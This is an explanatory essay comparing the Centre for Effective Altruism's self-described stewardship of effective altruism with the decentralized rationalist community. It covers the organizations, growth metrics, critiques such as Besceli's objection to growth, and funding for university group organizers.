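# Central Stewardship and Self-Organization in Effective Altruism and the Rationalist Community

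## How effective altruism and the rationalist community began and who does what

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to ask how they can do the most good with their time and money. The rationalist community is a looser set of people and groups who aim to think more accurately, and it grew up around the website LessWrong and several related blogs. The two share many members and a strong interest in the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. EA has a professional body, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), whose staff run conferences, support local and university groups and describe their role as stewardship of the movement. Rationalists have no such body and rely on volunteer meetups, personal blogs and a few organizations strongly shaped by their founders. People disagree about which arrangement works better, and much of the disagreement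 is about how each community coped with scandal and how many people each brought into AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

### From the drowning child to the Centre for Effective Altruism

EA owes much to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins a pair of shoes. Singer explained this with the principle that a person who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. The principle applies however far away the victim is and whether or not other people could help. Someone in a rich country who can save a distant life with a donation is therefore in the passer-by's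 position. The argument establishes a duty to give but leaves open which donation does the most good, the practical question that EA took up. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), Singer recalls that the pond example helped inspire a group of Oxford students who were trying to answer a question and had no plan to start a movement.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which applied the same reasoning to careers and is named for the approximate number of hours in a working life. Both groups wanted to pay staff, so they set up a shared charity. MacAskill recounts in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people involved in the new organization chose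 its name democratically on 3 December 2011, and that the term "effective altruism" came from that name.

The founders expected the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to be a legal shell with no public profile. It acquired its present functions piecemeal, after the movement had already begun. The timeline in *About CEA* dates the EA Global conferences to 2015, the donation platform EA Funds to 2017, and a formal Community Health team and a new version of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to 2018. By 2020 CEA was funding full-time organizers in 20 places.

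### From a mailing list to LessWrong

*Rationalists*, a critical primer (Kleske, 2026), traces the rationalist community to online forums of the early 2000s and to SL4, a mailing list that the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2001 to discuss machines far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky came to think that most people reasoned too poorly to judge this subject well. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how to reason better, and in 2009 he launched LessWrong, the site that came to host them.

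The Sequences start from the work of psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who documented systematic errors in human judgment. Yudkowsky thought people could learn to correct many of these errors. His standard for good reasoning was Bayesian, meaning that people should hold beliefs by degree and adjust each one according to how much more likely new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Readers who liked these ideas began to meet, and later to live and work together. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a member of the community, credits the Sequences with drawing it together. Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* attracted more people.

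The two movements have been in contact since EA began. The SL4 wiki had a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" as early as 2003, though the name is probably a coincidence. *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (Leslie 2025) calls EA the "sibling" of rationalism, which is about right, since someone can be a rationalist without giving to charity or pay for malaria nets without having read the Sequences.

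A 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA community building, offers some evidence on the overlap. It covered people doing or considering longtermist work (work to improve the far future, often by reducing the risk of human extinction). Thirteen of the 217 respondents, or 6%, described coming across two clusters of ideas independently. Some had found LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell separately and learned only later that the two were connected. The survey had not asked about this, and its analyst guessed that the true share was much higher. The funder's advisers had suggested the respondents, who came from the part of EA where rationalists are most numerous. EA as a whole is much broader. CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that for many years global health and development had received much more money than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective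 altruism wants to tell its own story*, November 2026).

### The main organizations

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs EA Global and the EA Forum and supports EA groups in cities and universities. It has also run EA Funds since July 2025. CEA ended 2025 with 66 core staff and spent $21.8 million on operations that year, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

Effective Ventures is the legal parent under which CEA and several other EA projects have operated. It was also called the Centre for Effective Altruism until its board changed the name, which EV Ops said was to avoid confusion with the project. Older documents that mention "CEA" may therefore mean either one. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had been a major source of EA money, Effective Ventures settled with the bankruptcy estate and announced in *EV updates* that it would turn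 its projects into independent legal entities. By early 2026 only CEA remained, and it planned to leave by mid-year.

80,000 Hours gives career advice. Its activities include a website, a podcast, a job board and a one-on-one service (80,000 Hours, 2025). It left Effective Ventures in April 2025.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is a grantmaker that works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funds far more than community building. In the August *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), it announced it was raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell-recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion.

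The oldest rationalist organization is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI spent years on mathematical research into controlling advanced AI and now mainly argues in public that nobody should build superintelligence yet. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) develops techniques for clearer thinking and teaches them at workshops. Brennan reports that CFAR's staff mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept those that seemed to help workshop participants.

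Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference center in Berkeley, California. This makes it the closest rationalist counterpart to CEA, though CEA has a considerably broader role, with a conference series, a grant fund and a network of supported groups. Astral Codex Ten is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, the successor to his Slate Star Codex. Its readers volunteer to run ACX meetups in many cities.

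### Four things that can be centralized

Calling a community "centralized" is imprecise because communities have several kinds of power, which different people can hold. The most important for comparing EA with the rationalists are money, formal authority, the choice of agenda and control over who gets in.

Funding is centralized when a project that one or two funders turn down has no other source of money. A large funder's role can extend to an organization's legal structure. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest backer, helped pay for CEA to become legally independent of its parent, Effective Ventures. *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) describes a recommended grant of $460,000 to Effective Ventures for the costs of the separation and a second grant to its American arm for the same purpose.

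Formal authority is the legal power to appoint and dismiss managers, approve budgets and close projects. The board of Effective Ventures in the United Kingdom has this power because its trustees are responsible for the charity's overall management and oversight. One trustee, Eli Rose, is also a program officer at Coefficient Giving and works on capacity-building for global catastrophic risks, the grantmaking area that covered the 2024 grant. Rose therefore has a role in both funding and oversight, which are separate powers. Neither gives authority over the movement. Trustees can replace the head of a charity, but they cannot tell a student group in another country what to discuss. eNCA describes EA as having no leader or spokesperson.

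A community's agenda is the set of problems and ideas it treats as important. In 2024 Robinson recommitted CEA to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting EA's general way of choosing between causes rather than any single cause such as AI. The board and search committee that appointed him had been open to other directions. The choice affects people outside CEA, because its staff decide what to show newcomers at events and online. But an agenda can have a central source without a central organization to set it. Yudkowsky shaped what rationalists think about more than anyone else, yet, as Brennan notes, he has consistently kept his distance from efforts to build the community.

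Control over entry is the power to decide who may attend, join or take part. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has this power over EA Global, where people apply and CEA admits those who meet its standard. Reporting on 2025, CEA counted holding its largest EA Global ever "without lowering the admissions bar" as an achievement. Its control covers only the conference, since anyone may call themselves an effective altruist and CEA has no membership roll. Still, many people meet employers and funders at conferences, so a rejected applicant can miss chances to find work or funding.

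### Two yardsticks: resilience and recruiting success

Resilience is a community's ability to prevent harm such as fraud or abuse, detect it, contain it and recover from it. Detection depends on how soon somebody notices the harm and whether the warning reaches a person who can act on it. A community contains harm when it keeps the damage from spreading to uninvolved people and projects. It recovers when it regains the members, money and trust that it lost.

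These abilities need to be judged separately because a measure that strengthens one may do nothing for another. 80,000 Hours expected to gain legal, financial and reputational independence by leaving Effective Ventures. The break-up of Effective Ventures mostly improves containment, since a claim against one charity no longer threatens the funds of the others. It does not help anyone notice misconduct earlier, and might make that harder because no single board now sees all the projects. Robinson told AFP that "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at the October 2026 conference in New York. That is evidence only about recovery, since attendance can be high even if the community is as likely to miss misconduct as before.

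Recruiting success also has four parts: how many people enter a field, how good their work is, what it costs to bring them in, and how many would have come anyway. Numbers and costs are the easiest to obtain, but they are also easy to read too much into. One reader of an update from 80,000 Hours divided the organization's costs by the hours people spent engaging with its material, and got $14.90 an hour in 2022 ($6.66 million over 446,000 hours) and $18.00 in 2024 ($10.4 million over 579,000 hours). Hours of engagement grew by about 30% and the cost per hour by about 21%. These figures don't measure whether people changed careers or whether those who did were good at their new jobs.

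The number who would have come anyway determines a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with the programme and what would have happened without it. If 100 people finish a course and 80 of them would have entered the field regardless, the course added 20 people, whatever its graduation list looks like. (It may also have made the other 80 better or faster, which is a separate benefit.)

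Visitors to the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) conferences and their local offshoots in 2025 made 151 full pledges and 205 trial pledges to Giving What We Can. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, for a total of 171.5, and estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 in lifetime donations that the donor would not otherwise have made. This implies about $2.6 million in additional donations. The estimate excludes what the pledgers would have given without a pledge, but it does not account for how many would have pledged without the conference. CEA said that it had not yet tried to work out its own share of the credit.

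Informal influence raises the same difficulty. When people had found Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story through a friend, the analyst of Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey generally credited the story rather than the friend. The analyst's reasoning, given in a footnote with some doubt about its consistency, was that any friend could have recommended the story but only that story could have had that effect. A common route into a field may therefore be easier to replace than a rare one. Differences in records make it even harder to compare the two communities. A selective programme keeps a list of the applicants it turned away, so a researcher can find out what they did instead, but a blog has no rejected applicants to follow up.

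## The case for a central steward of effective altruism

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used to describe their work as infrastructure and support. In March 2025, Robinson and his chief of staff wrote a strategy for 2025 and 2026 in which they committed CEA to the wider role of stewarding the EA community as a whole and argued that the community needed a steward.

Robinson believes that EA's principles are the best tools anyone has found for deciding how to do good with time and money, and that many more people should use them. He doubts this will happen unless somebody sets goals for the whole movement, supplies public goods and coordinates people who work for different organizations. Nobody is obliged to do any of this, so he argues that CEA's staff should not assume that anyone else will. He also thinks CEA is well placed to do it.

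A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, so people tend to supply too little of it. Robinson's main example is EA's reputation. Every charity that recruits effective altruists gains when the public thinks well of EA, but if one charity spent its own budget on improving public opinion, most of the benefit would go to others. He thinks EA organizations, including CEA, neglected communications for years and let critics define the movement. His example of failed coordination is fundraising. Organizations that could always go to Open Philanthropy (or, for a while, FTX) had little reason to look for other donors, which left the movement dependent on very few sources of money.

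The claim that nobody else will act is weaker for the shared goal of growth, because 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and hundreds of local groups all recruit people for their own reasons. Robinson makes the narrower claim that nobody had made a concerted effort to grow EA since FTX collapsed, and CEA itself had deliberately put growth aside in 2024.

Robinson also wavers on how well placed CEA is. Early in the strategy he says it is as well placed as anyone to be among the leading actors, but by the end he calls it "uniquely well-positioned". The first claim is easy to accept, since CEA already runs the main conferences and the main forum. The stronger claim is hardest to defend for reputation and fundraising, which a steward is supposed to take on because others won't. He concedes that CEA had little institutional knowledge of raising money from new sources, and it began 2025 with one full-time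 communications employee.

### Principles before causes

A steward has to decide what it is looking after, and Robinson had done so by August 2024, when the Centre for Effective Altruism published his decision to stay "principles-first". He named four principles. Scope sensitivity means treating a thousand lives saved as much more important than ten. A scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending one's own ideas. Impartiality means helping those who need it most, including strangers, animals and future generations. The last is recognizing tradeoffs, because time and money are limited.

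Robinson gave several reasons for promoting principles rather than a particular cause. People who share principles can change direction when they learn something new, while a community built only around AI safety might be slow to notice the next problem. People from different causes also learn from each other. He mentioned AI safety advocates who took advice from animal welfare campaigners on how to press companies for voluntary commitments. He also drew on his own experience. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety and failed. He later joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career devoted to helping others as much as he could, and he took AI safety seriously only after spending many hours with people who shared his principles but disagreed with him about causes.

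Robinson also acknowledged costs. In a single community, misconduct by someone in AI safety can hurt the credibility of animal advocates. Specialized organizations may also build expertise and contacts faster. He claimed that both his approach and cause-specific work should exist, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was suited to his approach, but not that it was clearly better. When 80,000 Hours later turned towards AI, CEA staff repeated that their approach had not changed.

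CEA still has to choose between causes when it plans conferences. At the EA Global conferences of 2023, a third of main-stage content covered questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), 21% about global health and development and 15% about animal welfare. Robinson attributes such choices to the opinions of CEA's staff, the wishes of its funders and the views of people who have thought hard about the question. He worries that relying on the last of these can be circular, because organizers can cite a survey of senior people at one meeting to justify an emphasis on existential risk, and then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next.

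Some readers found the principles too vague to be useful. One objected that nobody could use "recognition of tradeoffs" to predict what CEA would do. The objection seems fair if the principles are taken alone. They rule out turning CEA into an AI organization, but they do not determine how much of a conference should be about malaria.

### Responsibility without ownership

Robinson chose the word "stewardship" rather than "ownership" because he claims no right to make decisions that everyone else has to follow. He says CEA does not want to be the only leader and would welcome good conferences or forums run by others, even if they compete with its own. But he also wants his staff to feel responsible for anything EA needs until somebody has taken it on. He wants them to be willing to accept friction with other effective altruists, and to step in where they think they can do better than whoever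 is already doing the work.

The new role therefore differs from the earlier one mainly in initiative. CEA kept its existing programmes and added a duty to notice gaps anywhere in the movement, including in areas where it had no programme.

An episode in late 2026 shows how far a steward's power goes. Manifund, an EA fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister company Alameda Research, who had been convicted of fraud. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes "considerable uproar" over the hire. Robinson wrote that nobody runs EA, "including CEA", and that Manifund was free to make its own hiring decisions. He also criticized the decision at length as a breach of the community's trust, and announced that CEA would not give Manifund a platform in its programmes, such as a recruiting booth at events, for the foreseeable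 future. CEA could not stop the appointment, but it could penalize Manifund because it controls places where Manifund wants to be seen.

CEA's handling of a sexual harassment case among its own staff, for which Robinson has apologized, raises doubts about whether it has earned the standing to judge others on trust. In autumn 2024 an employee gave the HR department a document of complaints about a colleague, which also disclosed that the colleague had been sexually assaulted. Several staff members saw the document only as a confidential complaint to process, and CEA did not investigate its contents until the colleague went to the legal team in August 2025. Robinson called these serious mistakes and said that the burden of acting should never have fallen on the colleague.

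Stewardship differs most from ownership when it comes to reputation. One commenter on the strategy compared EA to a hotel chain made up of franchises. The company that owns a hotel brand writes detailed standards and binds its franchisees to them by contract before it advertises. CEA planned to advertise too, but it has no contracts with other EA organizations and cannot make them meet a standard. About the most it can do is withhold a conference booth. It is therefore promoting a name whose meaning depends on people it does not manage.

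### The engagement funnel and the first year's results

CEA measures growth with an engagement funnel, which sorts people into tiers by how involved they are. The widest tier includes people who are merely curious, and the narrowest is limited to those whose work already makes a significant contribution. CEA counts a person in a tier if they did something during the year that qualifies for that tier or a higher one, so someone who attends EA Global is also counted among the curious.

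| Tier | Examples of who counts | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | Viewed three or more pages of EffectiveAltruism.org, or clicked a link in the newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
| Repeatedly engaged | Finished an online course, or attended a community-organized EAGx conference | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Starting to act on EA principles | Attended EA Global | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
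| Making a significant contribution | Recent alumni of CEA programmes in recognizably high-impact roles | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

The target for each tier was 7.5 to 10%, and CEA achieved at least twice that. The figure for the last tier is partly extrapolated because a supplier's data became unavailable in November. The results reversed two years of moderate decline and cost little extra. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) put operating costs for 2025 at $21.8 million, 7% more than in 2024. The increase was only 0.4% without EA Funds and an Oxford office building that it had taken over during the year.

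CEA's core staff rose from 42 to 66. Of the 38 people who joined, 13 transferred from EA Funds and from the operations team of Effective Ventures. Nearly half of the net increase was in the in-house operations team, which grew from 5 people to 16 so that CEA could handle its own operations.

The results for public goods were weaker. CEA wanted seven communications staff by the end of the year and had three, after five hires and three departures. Robinson said this was because few candidates both understood EA and had the skills, and some were nervous about joining a movement with a damaged reputation. CEA redesigned EffectiveAltruism.org and gained 15% more followers on social media. Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found that people who knew of EA felt about as positive about it in early 2025 as they had a year before, and Robinson claimed little credit for that.

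CEA's main step on fundraising was to merge with EA Funds in July 2025. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other three funds were in what CEA called maintenance mode until they had full-time leaders. The Animal Welfare Fund already had a full-time leader, so its record supports hiring good fund managers more than it supports central stewardship itself.

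CEA did best at the task where it already had working programmes and where other groups were also active. It made the least progress on reputation, where the theoretical case for a steward is strongest. One year is too short to count this against the strategy, and Robinson had warned that some of the work might not produce results until the end of 2026. But this pattern makes the growth figures weak evidence of whether the movement needed a steward.

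These figures are also weaker evidence of growth than they seem, because they all count people who used CEA's programmes, and CEA ran more programmes. It held nine EA Summits (small introductory conferences), up from three, and attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. It also took over a board of job and training opportunities that would otherwise have closed. The widest tier grew by about 11,000 people. Within it, the number who viewed three or more pages of the website, which is a weak sign of interest in effective altruism, rose by about 9,200.

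Use of the EA Forum barely changed. Logged-in users rose by 1%, and the number who read at least 20 posts and also wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. If CEA's growth had strengthened the movement's public discussion, one would expect to see it there.

A yearly count doesn't show who left, either. If 500 veterans stopped coming to EA Global and 1,100 newcomers started, CEA would record growth of 600. Its staff reasonably prefer yearly counts to lifetime totals, because a person's attendance at one conference in 2017 doesn't show whether they are still involved.

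The figures also don't measure how much good was done. Rory Fenton, who joined in January 2026 to run strategy and evaluation, said that estimating CEA's effect on careers and donations was a top priority and that he was still learning the job. An earlier attempt to measure growth is a reason for caution. In October 2023 CEA estimated that the middle of the funnel had grown by 68% in a year and the early part by 30%. One persistent critic pointed out that Forum use, conference attendance and the number of donors to EA Funds had all been falling. Angelina Li, who works on growth at CEA, replied that her confidence intervals had been wide and that the estimate covered more than EA's own programmes. She added that CEA no longer relied on the method.

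### How 2026 has gone

CEA aims to grow each tier by 10 to 15% in 2026. That is higher than its 2025 target but lower than the growth it achieved that year, because Robinson wanted staff to spend 2026 preparing for much faster growth from 2027. He was pleased with attendance at the October conference in New York, but conference attendance is only part of one tier.

EA's reputation became a far more urgent concern than anyone had planned for. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a run of attacks by American officials in September. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called EA's ideology dangerous. According to Forlini, officials were using EA to discredit wider public worry about AI. eNCA reported that a White House memo accused effective altruists of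 preferring to save "shrimp over families".

eNCA quotes Robinson as seeing an opportunity in all this, because people had become curious about EA. His communications team was poorly prepared to take it. In spring 2025 he had been looking for a long-term leader for the team. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Director of Marketing and Communications* (2026), a job advertisement from 12 November, offers $220,000 a year to someone who will set strategy, hire senior staff and handle threats to CEA's reputation. So in the autumn when EA most needed somebody to speak for it, its steward was still trying to fill the post.

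Not everyone in the movement sees this as a failure. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told the same reporter that it is good for EA to have no leader, even if that means "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has also been slow to gain legal independence. In January 2024 it announced in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* that it would set up its own legal entities and bring its operations in-house. 80,000 Hours had announced the same decision a month earlier and finished in 2025. CEA hoped to finish by the middle of 2026, but it is unclear whether it has. A reader asked why CEA should bother leaving Effective Ventures when every other project had already left. Staff replied that the old structure was awkward for an organization like CEA, particularly because it required two chief executives, one in Britain and one in the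 United States.

### Harri Besceli's objection to growth

Harri Besceli, who agrees that EA needs a steward, made the most thorough criticism of the strategy in May 2026. He worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and returned in 2025 to help manage the EA Infrastructure Fund, leaving in March 2026. He also likes the principles-first approach but thinks CEA isn't following it. He argues that a steward of principles should first ask whether people in EA practise those principles, and that CEA's staff instead ask how many people are taking part.

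Robinson had called growth "Community Building 101". Besceli thinks it is closer to the first lesson of running a startup, and notes that both CEA and 80,000 Hours went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator. A startup can aim at revenue, which is easy to count and is roughly what its owners want. Nobody can count "doing the most good" that way, so community builders count a proxy, such as career changes. The proxy is then subject to Goodhart's law, which says that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good guide to what it was meant to measure.

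Besceli's central argument is that the funnel undermines open inquiry. Effective altruists like to say that EA is a question and not an ideology, but the people who build the funnel know roughly which jobs and donations they hope it will lead to. If organizers succeed only when members arrive at those answers, Besceli says, the question "How can I do the most good?" is no longer open. He blames himself for part of this, because he judged grants to local groups largely by the members who went on to promising jobs.

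Growth also changes who stays in EA. Some people accept its principles but doubt its most popular causes or its emphasis on numbers and economic reasoning. Colleagues see them as less committed, and they gradually leave. Organizers under pressure to raise engagement speed this up, because they find it easier to recruit people who already agree. Besceli credits CEA with some safeguards, such as a prize contest for criticism of EA, but he thinks they are fixes to a system that still favours people who agree.

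Besceli therefore claims that EA is "dying" even while its numbers rise. Many experienced people now call themselves "EA-adjacent" or have dropped the label. None of those he knows belongs to a local group, and only a handful are active on the Forum. Robinson tends to attribute such reluctance to EA's damaged reputation. Besceli thinks the funnel has nothing to offer people who have already reached its end, and that some of them had good reason to lose trust in EA after FTX. He would rebuild from the centre by making something that the most thoughtful long-standing members want to belong to. He would also have CEA inform the public about EA, including its faults, instead of looking for positive messages.

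His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. The people he knows are not a representative sample, and a 2022 Twitter poll, in which 70% of respondents called EA an ideology, could not have measured the effects of a strategy that began in 2025. CEA put growth aside in 2024, and participation in its programmes had been falling since 2023, so the departures he describes may have more to do with FTX, or with people getting older and busier, than with recruitment. The flat Forum figures are consistent with all of these explanations. His argument about incentives does not depend on this evidence, and CEA's published measures would not reveal the problem if he were right.

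Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had answered several of these points a year earlier, when readers discussing its strategy raised similar worries. One reader feared that crowds of newcomers would lower morale, and thought better governance and more openness about what went wrong would better repair the damage from FTX. Another saw a tension between growth and principles, because people absorb principles more slowly than slogans. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's growth work, replied that she was aiming for moderate growth over several years, which included keeping and re-energizing existing members. She was fighting to keep lower admission standards "off the table", and she asked local organizers not to change their methods because of the new emphasis. CEA staff also pointed to a New York University survey which suggested that students sympathetic to EA outnumbered those who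 were both sympathetic to it and familiar with it by more than five to one. If that is right, CEA can grow for a long time without recruiting people who are unsympathetic to its principles.

The first reader was largely satisfied, and said that "sustainable momentum" was a much better name for the plan than "growth". Besceli probably would not be satisfied, because McCurdy's safeguards maintain the quality of the people who join, while Besceli worries about what happens to their thinking afterwards. CEA has an internal rule that real impact comes before numerical targets, and it says it held back programmes that were not ready even though they would have helped it meet its goals. The rule protects against chasing numbers, but it does not help if the staff's idea of impact is itself the fixed answer that Besceli objects to.

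### Serving members or serving the world

The argument about growth stems from a disagreement about whom CEA works for. Robinson wrote in 2024 that he saw the community as "CEA's team, not its customers", and in 2025 that CEA exists to serve the world. He rejected dividing CEA's attention among causes according to community surveys, because some members have thought about the question far more than others. He expects serving the community and serving the world to coincide nearly always, because he thinks helping effective altruists is usually CEA's best way of doing good.

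Several members objected. Conferences, groups, the Forum and a community health team are all services to effective altruists, and one critic thought people should judge CEA by how well it serves them, just as they judge a cash-transfer charity by how well it serves the poor. The same critic suspected that calling members a team was a way to avoid answering their complaints. Another critic compared members to the parishioners of a church. One defender replied that the organization is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists, and another said that the mission clearly matters more than the people pursuing it.

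One concrete example of the dispute is EffectiveAltruism.org, the site most people find when they look the movement up. CEA runs it and has said that about half of the cause-specific material it curates should be about existential risk. The critic of CEA's growth estimates complained that the site does not tell visitors how CEA arrives at such proportions, or that CEA considers the views of its staff and funders but not those of ordinary members. CEA lists similar lapses, going back a decade, on a public page about its mistakes. Explaining the choice on the site would take little effort and would not require CEA to follow a members' vote.

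The best argument for the members' side came from a member of Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, who had run EA Global for roughly its first two years. He wrote that CEA has its power because people treat it as representing the community and let it solve their coordination problems. CEA took over the annual EA Summit because both it and the previous organizers thought the movement should have one central conference, and people gave it that position on the understanding that it would act on their behalf. He applied the same standard to Lightcone. Its staff have their own goals for LessWrong, but he said writers and commenters built the site with them and would be rightly angry if Lightcone banned long-standing contributors merely because it thought that best.

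Another commenter thought CEA's duty to listen varied with the programme. Anybody with enough money can hold a rival conference, so CEA may run its own much as it likes, provided it does not get in the way of others who want to meet in the same city that week. But a university can usually sustain only one EA group, and a group that CEA supports leaves little room for a competitor, so CEA has a much stronger duty to listen there.

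## Paid university organizers and selective conferences

Anyone can start an effective altruism group at a university without asking the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA influences student groups by offering grants and mentoring, and by controlling the conferences that keen members want to attend.

Most groups center on an introductory fellowship, a several-week course in which newcomers read about EA and discuss it in small groups. Student organizers then hold one-to-one conversations, often about careers, and encourage the most interested members to apply to a conference. Some also run weekend retreats.

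### How a group gets money and mentoring

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Group Support Grants* requires a group to have an active organizer approved as a "Funding Approved Organizer" before it can receive funding. Candidates fill out a form and have a 20- to 25-minute interview about their knowledge of EA and their instincts as an organizer. About three quarters of active lead organizers have passed. Those who fail can try again after six months, but CEA rejects the group's application unless another main organizer applies within two weeks.

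The group then submits a budget on CEA's template. CEA checks the budget against price guidelines, carries out due diligence and pays the grant. The organizer reports on the spending halfway through the grant and again at the end, and CEA will not consider a new grant until it has the reports.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) makes small grants to groups, by default $400 to $1,500 a year for a small group and $4,500 to $9,000 for a large one, adjusted for the local cost of living. At San Francisco prices, the money covers snacks at up to $5 a person and, for some groups, a two-night retreat at up to $150 a person. CEA will not pay for anyone's time or living costs. It also turns away groups devoted to a single cause, although an EA group may spend its grant on a course about AI safety. An older version of the rules in CEA's *Group support funding* set a much higher default for smaller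 groups, at $2,500 to $4,500 a year. Between August 2023 and June 2024, CEA gave 52 groups a total of $122,077, an average of about $2,350 (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024).

The Centre for Effective Altruism provides mentoring through a separate programme, the *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, which pays no stipend. The Centre promises participants a kick-off call, three one-hour calls with a mentor and four optional workshops, and recommends regular check-ins for the rest of the term. New organizers also get a sample plan for their first semester. In 2024, 189 organizers from 34 countries took part.

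### How organizers gained and lost their pay

Student organizers could once earn a good hourly wage. Until 2022 CEA paid some of them through its Campus Specialist programmes, which served selected "focus" universities. *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* announced the end of those programmes and referred organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, which had just launched two fellowships partly to replace them. The larger change for ordinary groups was the University Organizer Fellowship, which paid part-time and full-time organizers, covered group expenses, and was open to groups focused on EA, longtermism, rationality or particular causes. By April 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million to the fellowship's members.

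CEA still ran an accelerator for new groups, which offered a stipend and mentoring. But its grants for snacks and books were tiny compared with the $5.9 million Open Philanthropy spent, even accounting for the longer period and more kinds of group that sum covered.

In late 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand EA groups back to CEA at the end of the year and stop offering new stipends to undergraduates in any kind of group. Its staff thought CEA was better placed to judge EA groups because it was already mentoring them. The decision on stipends was harder because organizers had said in surveys that the money made them more motivated and effective and let them work longer hours, and a few said they could not have organized without it. But they had also said that other students often viewed the payments mildly or moderately negatively, and some organizers were reluctant to mention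 them. Undergraduate societies in other fields rarely pay their organizers. Open Philanthropy concluded that students who already had to explain unusual ideas should not also have to defend being paid.

Those wages were high for student work. Open Philanthropy's website listed $21 to $27 an hour for part-time undergraduates in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, objected that Open Philanthropy was wasting money by choosing less cost-effective grants to look frugal. He thought this also put organizers in an awkward position, because they would be teaching students to follow cost-effectiveness even when the results look strange, while their club's own funder had declined to do so. Another commenter replied that nobody had shown paid organizers to be more cost-effective. A group that asks people to be altruistic may recruit fewer of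 them if its leaders are paid, however hard those leaders work. The evidence cannot settle this, because Open Philanthropy, which described the benefit of stipends as substantive but not enormous, was relying on reports from people who were receiving them.

A student who was the only organizer of a university group raised a different objection. She had expected to need a job to cover her living costs, and said that a grant from Open Philanthropy was the most important thing that had allowed her to set the group up. She feared that without such grants, only well-off students would be able to lead groups. One reader guessed that few organizers were in her position. Another pointed to a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and three quarters of those said they worked to meet living costs. Joris Pijpers, who led CEA's university groups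 team, accepted that some organizers probably would not do the work without the stipend, and said he wanted to find out how many. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement proposed keeping stipends for students with financial need, at the usual campus wage. That would have met most of her objection and perhaps reduced some of the embarrassment.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2024) said it was exploring whether to pay part-time organizers again and hoped to publish its thinking by the summer. At the time it was funding only two full-time university organizers, whom it had taken over from Open Philanthropy. CEA's current grants still exclude pay. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* records that the funder closed the whole programme in July 2025 and now directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, an organization that supports them.

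The handover was not smooth for groups that depended on the remaining money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) paused grant payments in June and July 2025 and resumed them on 11 August. In *Apply now* (2025), CEA gave priority to universities whose terms began in August and said that too few groups had applied in the past.

CEA has also stepped back from Community Building Grants, its older programme for professional organizers. *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026) reports that the grants will continue, but that EA Funds now decides who receives them, and that the advice and other help that came with them has been merged or ended. CEA had concluded that the programme could not grow enough to fit its strategy. It has considered running a city group itself to test a model that others could copy, but does not plan to do so soon.

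### The ten pilot universities

While ordinary groups were losing stipends, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began giving more attention to groups at a few elite universities. Its *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* (2024) lists Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Fifteen organizers from these universities got mentors in July instead of late August so they could prepare before term. They also attended a planning retreat in Boston and were due to attend a workshop on keeping students involved after the introductory fellowship.

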